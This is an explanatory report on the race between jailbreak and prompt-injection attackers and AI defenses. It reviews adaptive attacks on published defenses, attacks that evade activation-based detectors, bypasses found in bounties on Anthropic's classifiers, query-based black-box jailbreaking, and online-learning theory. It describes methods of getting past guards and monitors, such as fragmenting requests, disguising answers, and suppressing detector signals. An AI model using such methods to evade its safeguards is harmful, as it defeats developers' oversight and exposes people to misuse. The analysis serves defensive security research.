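# Can AI defenses learn from live attacks as fast as attackers adapt?

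## What is an episode, and what does each side learn during it?

Companies that run AI language models defend them against users who seek help the company does not want the model to give, and against outsiders who try to turn the model against its users. These attackers rarely stop at one try. An *adaptive attacker* revises each attempt in response to how the defense behaves. Many defenses stay the same from one release to the next. A *static defense* does not change during the period under study, even if its makers worked hard to strengthen it beforehand. An *online defense* changes in response to the traffic it handles after release. For example, the operator may retrain part of it on a newly found attack, or a program may add a rule. Whether online defenses can keep up depends on how fast each side learns and on the period over which we compare them.

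### Attacks, guards and error rates

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up two years of government testing, calls a jailbreak "universal" if it works across a range of malicious requests. The institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tried.

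In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the system will act on them against its user or operator. The attacker is usually someone other than the user. Most such text has little effect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections from public web pages, which took effect in 50 of 1,200 trials on small models and in 5 of 800 on closed-source ones.

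As a harmless example of a jailbreak, suppose a newspaper offers its crossword readers a chatbot configured to give hints but never answers. A reader asks for 14 across, and the bot refuses. The reader asks for a list of words that would fit the squares, and the bot refuses again. Then the reader pastes in the finished grid with only 14 across blank and asks for a proofread, and the bot fills it in. The reader now has the answer and a phrasing that will probably work on tomorrow's puzzle.

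The newspaper might respond by adding a *guard classifier*, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe and blocks those it labels unsafe. The guard's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, and its *false negative rate* is the share of harmful inputs it misses. A miss does not always lead to a successful attack, since the model behind the guard may still refuse.

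The *attack success rate* needs more care, because some researchers count attempts and others count harmful goals, with several attempts at each. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If all ten attempts had the same independent chance, that chance would be about 7%. So one and the same defense has a success rate of 50% or 7%, depending on what one counts. (Attackers who learn from each refusal do better on later attempts, which would put the first-try figure lower still.)

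### Three lengths of episode

"Episode" is the usual word for the period over which learning happens, but it has no fixed length. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one task that an AI agent carries out from request to finish. That is too short for some of the questions here, so the comparison needs episodes of three different lengths.

The shortest kind of episode is an *attack run*, a series of attempts at one goal in one sitting. It ends when the attacker succeeds or gives up. The crossword reader's three messages are one example. Runs can be very short. In a test by Le and colleagues, an automated attacker needed a median of three rounds per harmful goal against an undefended model.

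A *campaign* is everything one attacker does against a system, across many runs and possibly many accounts. Campaigns can last for months. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreaks that people posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites during ChatGPT's first year. The users of 28 accounts kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with about nine jailbreaks per account.

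The longest episode is the *life of a technique*, from its first working use to the point where it no longer works on the systems people want to attack. Most people who use a technique did not invent it. In 2023, the earliest of the five most effective jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection had been online for over 240 days. Safeguards have improved a good deal since then, but old techniques still sometimes work. FAR.AI, a research organization that tests safeguards, set a minimal standard for handling a list of readily accessible jailbreaks, and its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists multiple frontier models that fall short of it.

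A defense can lose at one of these episode lengths and win at another. If the operator needs a day to produce a fix, every run that finds a new hole succeeds, but the technique may stop working by the end of the week.

### What each side sees

An attacker typing into a chat window sees the model's reply at once, which gives a clear signal of whether the attempt worked. A refusal is also useful, because it shows which phrasing to drop. But a model can comply and still be wrong, and the UK AI Security Institute cautions that its own compliance figures do not measure whether the information is accurate. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may never see what a model did with them, because the reply goes to someone else.

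The operator's logs hold every attempt by every user, including the successful ones. But nothing in the logs marks the successful attacks, because the guard labeled them safe. A person or a slower, more careful program has to go back and find them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) build this delay into their experiments by assuming that the operator can detect a jailbroken answer only after the user has received it. They assume this because users expect text to appear as the model writes it, reviewing every output takes computing power, and some kinds of review, such as a human reading the exchange, are slow. The system that Le and colleagues built has the same delay. A judge model scores a task only after the agent has finished it, so a successful attack can improve the defense only for later tasks.

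The operator, however, can combine evidence from all its users, while a lone attacker has only the results of their own attempts. One discovered attack can also lead to a fix that covers every user.

Attackers can also learn from each other. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies how attacks spread in Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player writes instructions that tell a language model to guard a virtual bank account, then tries to talk other players' models into granting access. The game shows players the full text and result of each attack on their account. Across 563,349 records from 2023 and 2024, when an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the attack failed. Of the reuse that took place within two weeks, 81% happened in the first day.

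### What a defense can change

An online defense has to change something, and there are four candidates.

The developer can retrain the main model, which changes its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior. Retraining can change that behavior deeply, but Le and colleagues consider the cost of repeating it for every new attack family or base model a main weakness of existing defenses.

Retraining only the *guard classifier* leaves the main model alone, so the operator has much less to rebuild and recheck.

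The operator can also leave all weights unchanged and add to a store of *rules or memory*. In Le and colleagues' system, a language model turns each judged failure into a short policy on what to check for and how to respond. The software then shows the agent the most relevant policies before its next task.

Last, a *running score* for each user rises with suspicious requests, and the system becomes stricter as it rises. On the crossword bot, two refused requests for 14 across within a minute might send the third to a stricter check. The score can change during an attack run, before anyone has confirmed that an attack succeeded. But it carries little knowledge from one user to the next, and a clumsy but honest reader can look much like a persistent cheat.

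### From first success to working fix

*Response latency* is the time from the first success of a new attack to the moment a working fix is live. In that time, the operator must notice that something went wrong, label it (confirm that it was an attack and identify what kind), generalize from the example to its likely variants, test the fix, and deploy it. Peng and colleagues designed their method, rapid response, to speed up the generalizing step. It aims to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

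The slowest part need not be the technical one. Tensor Trust gives players the labels by recording which attacks succeeded, yet most breaches went without a quick repair. Chen and colleagues found that the account's owner came back within a week after only 27% of breaches. In those cases, 32% had a changed defense live within an hour of the breach and 78% within the week. Over all breaches, the figures drop to 9% and 21%. A company with security staff on shift should notice a breach sooner than players of a free game, but it has to produce its own labels.

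Testing a fix matters even when time is short, because a bad fix can block harmless users. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a defense for AI agents that writes its own detection rules. In one experiment, an attacker rewrote malicious inputs until 38 of them got past the rules, and those 38 were then fed back for one update. The new rules caught all 38, but the false positive rate on a set of harmless inputs rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be 16,000 more wrong blocks daily. Because the update had just learned from those 38 inputs, catching them doesn't show how well the rules would do on new ones.

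### A simple model of the race

Call the response latency L. Call the attacker's *search time* A: the time needed to find a new working attack after the operator blocks the last one. The race then goes in cycles. An attack starts working, and for a time L it keeps working. The fix goes live, and for a time A nothing works. Then the attacker finds something new and the cycle starts over. Each cycle lasts L + A, so a working attack exists for this share of the time:

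L / (L + A)

If L and A vary from cycle to cycle, the formula holds in the long run using their averages. If a fix takes one hour, the share is 10% when the next search takes nine hours and 86% when it takes ten minutes.

| Time to fix (L) | Search takes 10 minutes | Search takes 9 hours | Search takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 99% | 73% | 17% |
| 1 week | 99.9% | 95% | 58% |

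Only the ratio of the two times matters. Hardening a defense raises A, and responding quickly lowers L. Against a static defense, L is infinite because the first successful attack keeps working. Models with downloadable weights are an extreme case because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, the developer cannot patch copies that run on other people's computers.

The values of A in the table are plausible. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system, and over seven hours to develop a new one for another system released six months later. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from late 2025, a researcher at the institute said the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours across different companies' latest models. These figures measure how long skilled people took to break a system for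 the first time, before any fix in response. Breaking it again after a fix could take less time, because the attacker already knows the system, or more, because the easiest vulnerabilities are gone. Figures for L are scarcer. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

The open share doesn't measure how often new attacks succeed for the first time. Suppose A is nine hours and the operator cuts L from 15 hours to one. The open share falls from 63% to 10%, but the cycle shrinks from 24 hours to ten, so the attacker gets 24 first successes in ten days instead of ten. Quick fixes limit how long each hole is usable, but that helps little if a single use does the damage.

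Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, separate these two things explicitly. In their model the attacker and the defender race to find the same hole, and the chance that the attacker gets there first is the attacker's rate of discovery divided by the sum of both rates. If the attacker would find it at a rate of one a day and the defender at three a day, that chance is 25%. How long the hole then stays open depends on a separate repair rate. Doubling the repair rate halves the expected time open and leaves the 25% where it was, so long as the attacker tries equally hard. (A rational attacker may try less hard, since a hole that closes quickly is worth less.)

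One strong assumption behind the L/(L+A) formula is that each fix closes only the current attack. Some evidence supports this. Shen and colleagues found that a ChatGPT version from November 2023 blocked most of the jailbreaks they had collected, but changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate across harmful questions from 48% to 86%. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders* (2026) reports a contest over software vulnerabilities in which the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds where the defender had changed the code, although these rounds came from continuing sessions and were not independent trials.

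Other fixes block more than the attack that prompted them. After Tensor Trust players changed a breached defense, close variants of the winning attack succeeded 22% of the time, down from 52%, while the same variants' success rate against other players stayed at about 25%. A calculation by Majumdar and Chavan shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks in ten families of 100, and testers find one of the 1,000 at random each round. Their formula gives about 7,485 rounds to close everything if each repair covers one attack, and about 29 if each covers the whole family. The calculation assumes that no later update undoes an earlier repair, as L/(L+A) does implicitly. In the simple model, a fix that generalizes lengthens A.

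The formula also assumes that the attacker starts the next search as soon as a fix takes effect. Real attackers may stop instead, and 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data did so only once. A patient attacker can also search ahead and keep several working attacks in reserve, in which case A is close to zero until the reserve runs out.

The calculation also assumes a single attacker. If ten people search independently, each needing nine hours on average, with success equally likely at any moment, the first of them gets through after 54 minutes on average. With a one-hour fix, the share of time the system is open to attack rises from 10% to 53%. Attackers also gain by sharing techniques, especially when many operators each maintain their own defense, as the players of Tensor Trust do. A shared technique then keeps working against some operators until the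 slowest has responded, whereas a company that serves its model from its own computers can block a copied attack for everyone with one fix.

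## How long does a fixed defense hold against an attacker who adapts?

A static defense stays broken once an attacker finds a way through, so it lasts only as long as that first search takes. Before release, developers try to lengthen the search by training the model on known attacks, adding guard classifiers and paying people to try to break the resulting system. It is hard to measure how well this works, and the most common method makes defenses look much stronger than they are.

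### The attacker's loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop common to most adaptive attacks. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each by how the system reacts, and uses the most promising ones to decide what to propose next. A person can do this by trial and error, as the crossword reader did. A program can have a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, or train a language model by rewarding each attempt that comes closer to the goal. If the attacker has a copy of the target model, a program can also calculate which changes in wording push the model toward the desired answer.

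The scoring step depends on what the attacker can see. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can read everything the model computes. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. The output sometimes includes a numerical score, but a commercial service usually returns only an answer or a refusal.

Many tests of defenses don't let the attacker adapt. Researchers run a published collection of attacks against the new defense and report the share that succeed. Suppose the newspaper tests its crossword guard on 200 known tricks, and one in 1,000 possible tricks would get past it. There is an 82% chance that all 200 fail and the newspaper reports a success rate of zero. A reader who makes 3,000 random tries has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and a reader who learns from each refusal will need fewer tries.

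The published attacks are also a biased sample. The collection includes only attacks that have become known, and *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that providers patch exact prompts once they circulate widely. If developers trained the defense on the same public attacks, much of the test was already in its training data.

Scores on a set of test attacks are still useful for comparing versions. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence of progress against the kinds of attack in those tests, but someone has to search for other kinds to learn how long an attacker would need to find one.

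### Twelve published defenses

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. A test scenario counts as one success even if the search took hundreds of attempts to find an attack that worked.

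| Kind of defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers that keep the model on its proper task | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks | Retrains the model on attacks collected or generated beforehand | 96% to 100% against all three |
| Guard classifiers | Label inputs or outputs and block the unsafe ones | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
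| Hidden checks | Run a secret side task that an injection would disturb | 95% against one, success in every case against the other |

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is largest on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against AI agents. Two of the prompting defenses let through as little as 1% of the benchmark's own attacks, but more than 95% when the attacker could search for attacks that worked. The rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%.

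Many of the injections that got past the guard classifiers read like routine office notices, and a guard strict enough to catch them would also block many real notices. Nasr and colleagues still think such guards are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

Knowing the design of MELON, one of the hidden checks, helps an attacker defeat it. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless dummy task. If the agent takes the same actions again, something in the content it read must be causing them. Even without information about this check, an automated attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios. One that had the paper describing it succeeded in 95%, an increase of 19 percentage points.

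Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could fail, however long that took, so their study only partly shows how much effort the attacks required. They deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets. The automated attack on the guard classifiers also received each guard's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. But they also ran a contest for more than 500 human attackers, who had only limited feedback. On a subset of scenarios where the study compared the two, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

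Work on image classifiers suggests how to harden models better. Nasr and colleagues point out that training classifiers on a fixed stock of attacks also failed as soon as someone adapted. Meaningful protection came from running the attacker's search during training, so that the model was continually trained on new attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. Even then, the protection covered only the kinds of attack that the search could produce.

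### Detectors that read the model's internal activations

Some researchers have tried to detect attacks by reading a language model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Some patterns in these numbers tend to appear with harmful requests or with refusals. An attacker chooses the words but controls the activations only indirectly, so a detector that reads activations might be harder to fool than one that reads text.

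Two studies from 2026 tested this idea against white-box attackers. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked a detector that flags a prompt when two internal signals are both high, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak. In tests by JBShield's developers, an attack modified to evade the detector had a reported success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Derya and Sunar redesigned the attack three times, learning from each version's failures. Because JBShield needs both signals, the attack only had to suppress one. The final version succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the best. It worked whether the detector had been calibrated on 10 examples of each kind of prompt or on 50, so more calibration data would probably not have stopped it.

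*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even worse result for HiddenDetect, which measures how closely a prompt's activations resemble those that precede a refusal. The researchers set the detector to a 5% false positive rate and then optimized attacks against it. The share of attacks that escaped detection and also drew a harmful answer was 78% on one small model and 90% on another.

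Each study also offers a replacement that follows activations through many layers of the model, while the older detectors checked fewer places. Derya and Sunar could get only 7% of attacks past theirs, with 13 times the computation. The detector that Zhang and colleagues built still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on one of the models. These results are better, but in both cases the people who designed the defense also designed the attack on it. JBShield's developers had done the same, and their 0% result did not hold when someone else attacked the defense.

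These attackers had full access to the model and the detector, which users of a hosted chatbot lack. Someone who has a model's weights has little reason to fool a detector because, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out, they can switch off any extra monitoring and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. For hosted models, the two studies are mainly a reason not to assume that internal signals are hard to fake. They don't estimate how long a black-box attacker would need.

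### The case for hardening

The best evidence that hardening can work comes from Anthropic, which has tested successive versions of one defense on large groups of paid attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes the training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. Anthropic then makes more examples by translating these, rewording them and combining them with jailbreak techniques. One classifier checks the user's input, while the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway.

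Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win the full amount, an attacker had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They filed 113 reports, and none succeeded on all ten questions. Many of the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points through volume.

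However, that version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5%, but that test used attacks Anthropic had assembled in advance. The version that people attacked for thousands of hours was therefore not the one with the low refusal rate.

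Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked the older design again and found two weak spots. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent by itself. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This took more compute, so later versions run a lighter check first. In the production version, that check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's own activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the larger classifier.

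| Version | Attack attempts | Serious bypasses | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

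The drop in cost is enormous, and the refusal rate is low enough for a commercial product. The improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table because it rests on very few serious bypasses, meaning attacks that get usable answers to more than five of eight target questions. If the production version were as easy to break as the older design, we would expect 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none.

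The production version uses a probe, a detector that reads the model's activations. This kind of detector did very badly in the white-box studies, but Anthropic's attackers could not see the probe's score or calculate how to lower it. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the larger classifier, so an attack that fools one has a fair chance of failing on the other.

The person who found the one serious bypass of the production version needed 30 hours, but that figure leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. All participants together searched for about 1,736 hours. Thirty hours may be the right order of magnitude for a talented, determined individual, while 1,736 is closer to what an average participant would need. Both are far longer than the ten minutes an expert needed to bypass one leading system only a year or two earlier.

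### How long experts need

Anthropic's paid attackers were a mixed group, and the best specialists are faster. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

AISI has the longest public record of how long experts take to find jailbreaks. Their search time rose from ten minutes to over seven hours for biological misuse, and newer figures cover hacking. In spring 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cyber requests to GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

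Expert search times rose from minutes to hours, and the published figures have since stayed at hours, but this doesn't prove that progress has stopped. The institute suggests that misuse is easier to block when few harmless requests resemble it, which makes biology an easier case than hacking, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The testers have also had more practice and built better tools, so six hours in 2026 may represent a stronger defense than six hours in 2025.

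Hardening also tends to protect only the areas a company has worked on. In *State of Jailbreaks*, jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. FAR.AI found a similar pattern in two versions of Grok. Its expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was at least about as vulnerable in the other four areas tested. More capable models are not automatically safer, either. In one AISI comparison, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

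*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for different companies' models, meaning an attack that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in an area. In July 2026, FAR.AI researchers combined known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-designed ones. At the rate the random attacks succeeded, finding a universal jailbreak would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated cost for those two is at least $14,000.

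That is a strong argument for hardening, since it shows that ordinary engineering can block a large stock of known techniques. But none of the 1,500 attacks adapts to the model's responses. FAR.AI left adaptive methods out because of their cost, and says that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. GPT-5.6 bears this out. It passed the fixed test, yet experts who could adapt had broken it in every round before launch. (OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks they reported by the time FAR.AI ran its test.)

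### Counting queries instead of hours

An automated attacker's effort is easier to count in queries, or inputs sent to the system. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a black-box attack whose only feedback is whether the guard classifier blocked each input. The attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and cost about $330. With some additional prompting, the model's answers to harmful biology questions then scored 68% on average for technical detail, up from zero. The attack took about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI says that more than 3,700 hours of earlier human attacks on the Anthropic system had produced only one full success.

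The $330 figure understates the protection the defense gave. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary account that triggered the guard so often would probably have been banned.

How long a search takes depends on how fast the attacker can send queries. At one query per second, 660,000 queries take about seven and a half days, but with 100 running in parallel they take less than two hours. The operator has a good deal of control over the search time because it decides how many queries an account may send and how many blocked requests it will tolerate. AISI therefore recommends watching for suspicious patterns across many requests, since better classifiers that judge one exchange at a time may not be enough.

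Developers can use automated search too. OpenAI says it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, or about 80 years of work for a single chip. This search is much closer to the hardening that worked for image classifiers than training on a list of old attacks is. Even so, AISI's experts kept finding more jailbreaks.

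### What hardening leaves open

Hardening has raised the time an expert needs to break through from minutes to hours in the best-defended areas, and the time a less experienced attacker needs to days or more. This can be valuable even if it doesn't last. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare.

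But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak after a long search can reuse it for other questions, and a beginner who could never have found it can use a shared copy.

Attackers used to face another obstacle, because many of the tricks that got past a guard also made the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such tricks with Claude Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This obstacle is disappearing as attacks improve. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% of harmful biology queries past Anthropic's classifiers on three models, while reducing the models' ability by less than 5%.

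The L/(L + A) formula shows how much the extra search time helps once the operator does respond. Suppose hardening raises the time needed to find a working attack from ten minutes to seven hours, and each new search takes as long as the first. If every fix takes a day, the share of time during which a working attack exists falls from 99% to 77%. If every fix takes an hour, it falls from 86% to 12.5%.

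Later searches for jailbreaks may well be shorter than the first. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks that AISI reported for GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

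## What does learning theory say about a defender whose opponent reacts?

A defender who wants lasting protection has to learn from the attacks that get through. *Online learning*, a branch of mathematics, gives limits on how many successful attacks a defender must endure while learning. The best-known limits hold against adaptive attackers because their proofs require no assumptions about how the attacker chooses inputs.

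### Ten mistakes for 1,024 rules

Littlestone set out the basic model in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). In each round, the learner receives an input, labels it, and then finds out the true label. For a guard classifier, the labels are "harmful" and "harmless", and a mistake is an attack it lets through or a harmless request it blocks.

Suppose the newspaper with the crossword bot describes each request by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a filled-in grid. Some of the ten are signs of cheating, and the right rule blocks any request that shows at least one. Nobody knows yet which features are signs of cheating, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate rules.

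The *halving algorithm* keeps a list of the rules that fit everything seen so far, and labels each new request by a majority vote among them. If the vote is wrong, at least half of the listed rules were wrong, and the algorithm deletes them. Starting from 1,024 rules, one mistake leaves at most 512, two leave at most 256, and ten leave only one. The algorithm never deletes the right rule, so the last one left must be right. With N candidate rules, it makes at most log₂(N) mistakes.

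The defender therefore makes at most ten mistakes, counting both successful attacks and wrongly blocked requests. This holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and can predict every vote, because the proof covers every possible sequence of requests. But Littlestone points out that the proof doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. All ten might come in the first hour, or the last might come years later.

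A set of rules can be easier or harder to learn than its size suggests. The *Littlestone dimension* measures this difficulty exactly. It is defined using a tree in which each branching point holds an input and its two branches stand for the two possible labels. If every path from top to bottom fits at least one rule in the set, an opponent can follow the tree down and always pick the label that makes the learner wrong. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree whose paths are all equally long. Littlestone proved that it equals the number of mistakes the best non-randomizing learner makes in the worst case.

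For the newspaper's rules the dimension is ten, because an opponent can test one feature at a time. If each of the 1,024 rules instead blocked a single exact phrase, the dimension would be one, because the guard can let everything through until an attack works, and that attack reveals the phrase. The dimension can also be infinite. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the example of cut-offs on a continuous scale. Many guards use such a cut-off and block any request that scores above it. An opponent who can produce any score can keep picking one in the middle of the range still in doubt. If the newspaper considers only 1,000 possible cut-offs, the limit is nine mistakes.

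### When no rule is perfect

If every rule in the set makes some mistakes, theorists compare the learner with the fixed rule that would have made the fewest. The learner's *regret* is the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with that rule. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the best rule makes k mistakes and the Littlestone dimension is M, a learner that randomizes can keep its regret to about √(kM) + M, up to a constant factor. For k = 1,000 and M = 10, that is roughly 110 extra mistakes, ignoring that factor. A learner that doesn't randomize may make about twice as many mistakes as the best rule.

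An online defense with low regret does almost as well as the best static defense in the set. If that static defense lets 1,000 attacks through, the online defense can let through slightly more and still have low regret.

Still, a defender who starts out knowing nothing can learn to match the best fixed defense. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed this for a company protecting its network. The paper's proactive defender knows every weakness in advance and divides a fixed budget among them once. The reactive defender knows of no weaknesses at first, and after each attack moves some budget toward the ones the attacker used. Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender approaches the average profit against the best proactive one.

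The result requires a defender who can see how past attacks worked, move money freely, and survive any single attack. Barth and colleagues also assume that each increase in defense spending makes an attack slightly more expensive. They deliberately leave out the patch-by-patch contest, where a fix either stops an attack or doesn't, and fixing jailbreaks is often closer to that.

### What late labels cost

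The halving algorithm needs each label before the next request arrives. An operator rarely has it that soon, because someone must first find the successful attacks in the logs.

Suppose every label arrives d rounds late. The defender can run d + 1 copies of the learner and use them in turn. By a copy's next turn, the label for its previous request has arrived, so each copy learns as if there were no delay. If each copy makes at most M mistakes, together they make at most (d + 1) × M. With labels 50 rounds late, the newspaper's limit rises from 10 to 510. In the worst case, an attacker finds a hole and repeats the attack 51 times before the guard can react, then does the same with nine more holes.

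Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit the method of rotating copies to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) and extend it to delays that vary. Mesterharm (2005), in *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback*, studied how delay affects mistake bounds. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the data, but only adds to it when the data arrive at random. A service whose attackers mostly paste in old jailbreaks should therefore suffer less from slow labels than one whose attackers adapt.

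These results measure delay in requests, not hours. On a service with a million requests a day, a one-hour delay covers about 41,700 requests, which raises the limit from ten to about 417,000. To do that much damage, an attacker would have to send hundreds of thousands of requests during the delays. Capping requests per account therefore also reduces the damage that slow labels allow. The delay corresponds to the response latency L in the L/(L + A) model.

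A few very late labels weaken the regret guarantee only slightly. Quanrud and Khashabi proved in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that the regret of standard algorithms grows no faster than the square root of the total delay, even if an adversary chooses the delays. Suppose a million labels each take one round to arrive. If ten of them take an extra 10,000 rounds, the total delay rises by 10% and the regret bound by about 5%.

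### Requests that the guard blocks

Some labels never arrive. When a guard blocks a request, the model gives no answer, so nobody sees whether the answer would have been harmful. Theorists call this one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, because you can tell whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, where people seldom check the emails it has thrown out.

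One-sided feedback can cause no extra mistakes or a great many. Suppose there are 1,024 kinds of request and only one is an attack. The guard can allow everything until the attack succeeds and then block that kind, making one mistake in total. Now suppose only one kind is harmless and the rest are attacks. With full labels, the guard could block everything until it learned that it had blocked a harmless request, again making one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it never learns this, so it must either keep blocking the harmless kind or let attacks through to find it. A formula from Helmbold and colleagues (2000), restated by Raman and colleagues, implies an average of at least 250 mistakes over a million requests in the worst case.

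Raman and colleagues show that for some infinite sets of rules, the number of mistakes under one-sided feedback can keep growing with the square root of the number of requests. Full labels would keep the number of mistakes below a fixed limit for the same sets of rules.

An operator can partly solve this problem by having people review a random sample of blocked requests. That reveals some of the missing labels without giving anyone a harmful answer, but it takes staff time, and reviewers may mislabel some requests.

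### What false labels cost

A single false label can make the halving algorithm permanently delete the right rule. Attackers may try to cause such errors through *poisoning*, planting data that a defender will learn from so that the updated defense fails in a way the attacker chose.

A more forgiving algorithm gives a rule less weight after each apparent error instead of deleting it. If k labels are false, the right rule seems to have made k mistakes, so the formulas from Filmus and colleagues apply again. Without randomizing, each false label adds about two mistakes to the limit. (This counts mistakes against the labels that the learner received, some of which are false.)

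False labels can do much more damage when feedback is also one-sided. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) studies sets of rules for which mistakes keep growing over time. Over T requests with k false labels, a learner that randomizes makes about k + √T mistakes in the worst case, while one that doesn't, and that an attacker can therefore predict perfectly, makes about √(kT). With 100 false labels in a million requests, that is 1,100 mistakes compared with 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

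### How well the theory fits jailbreaks

The limit of ten depends on one of the 1,024 rules being right. If a reader cheats in a way that involves none of the newspaper's ten features, every rule lets the request through, so voting among them can't catch it.

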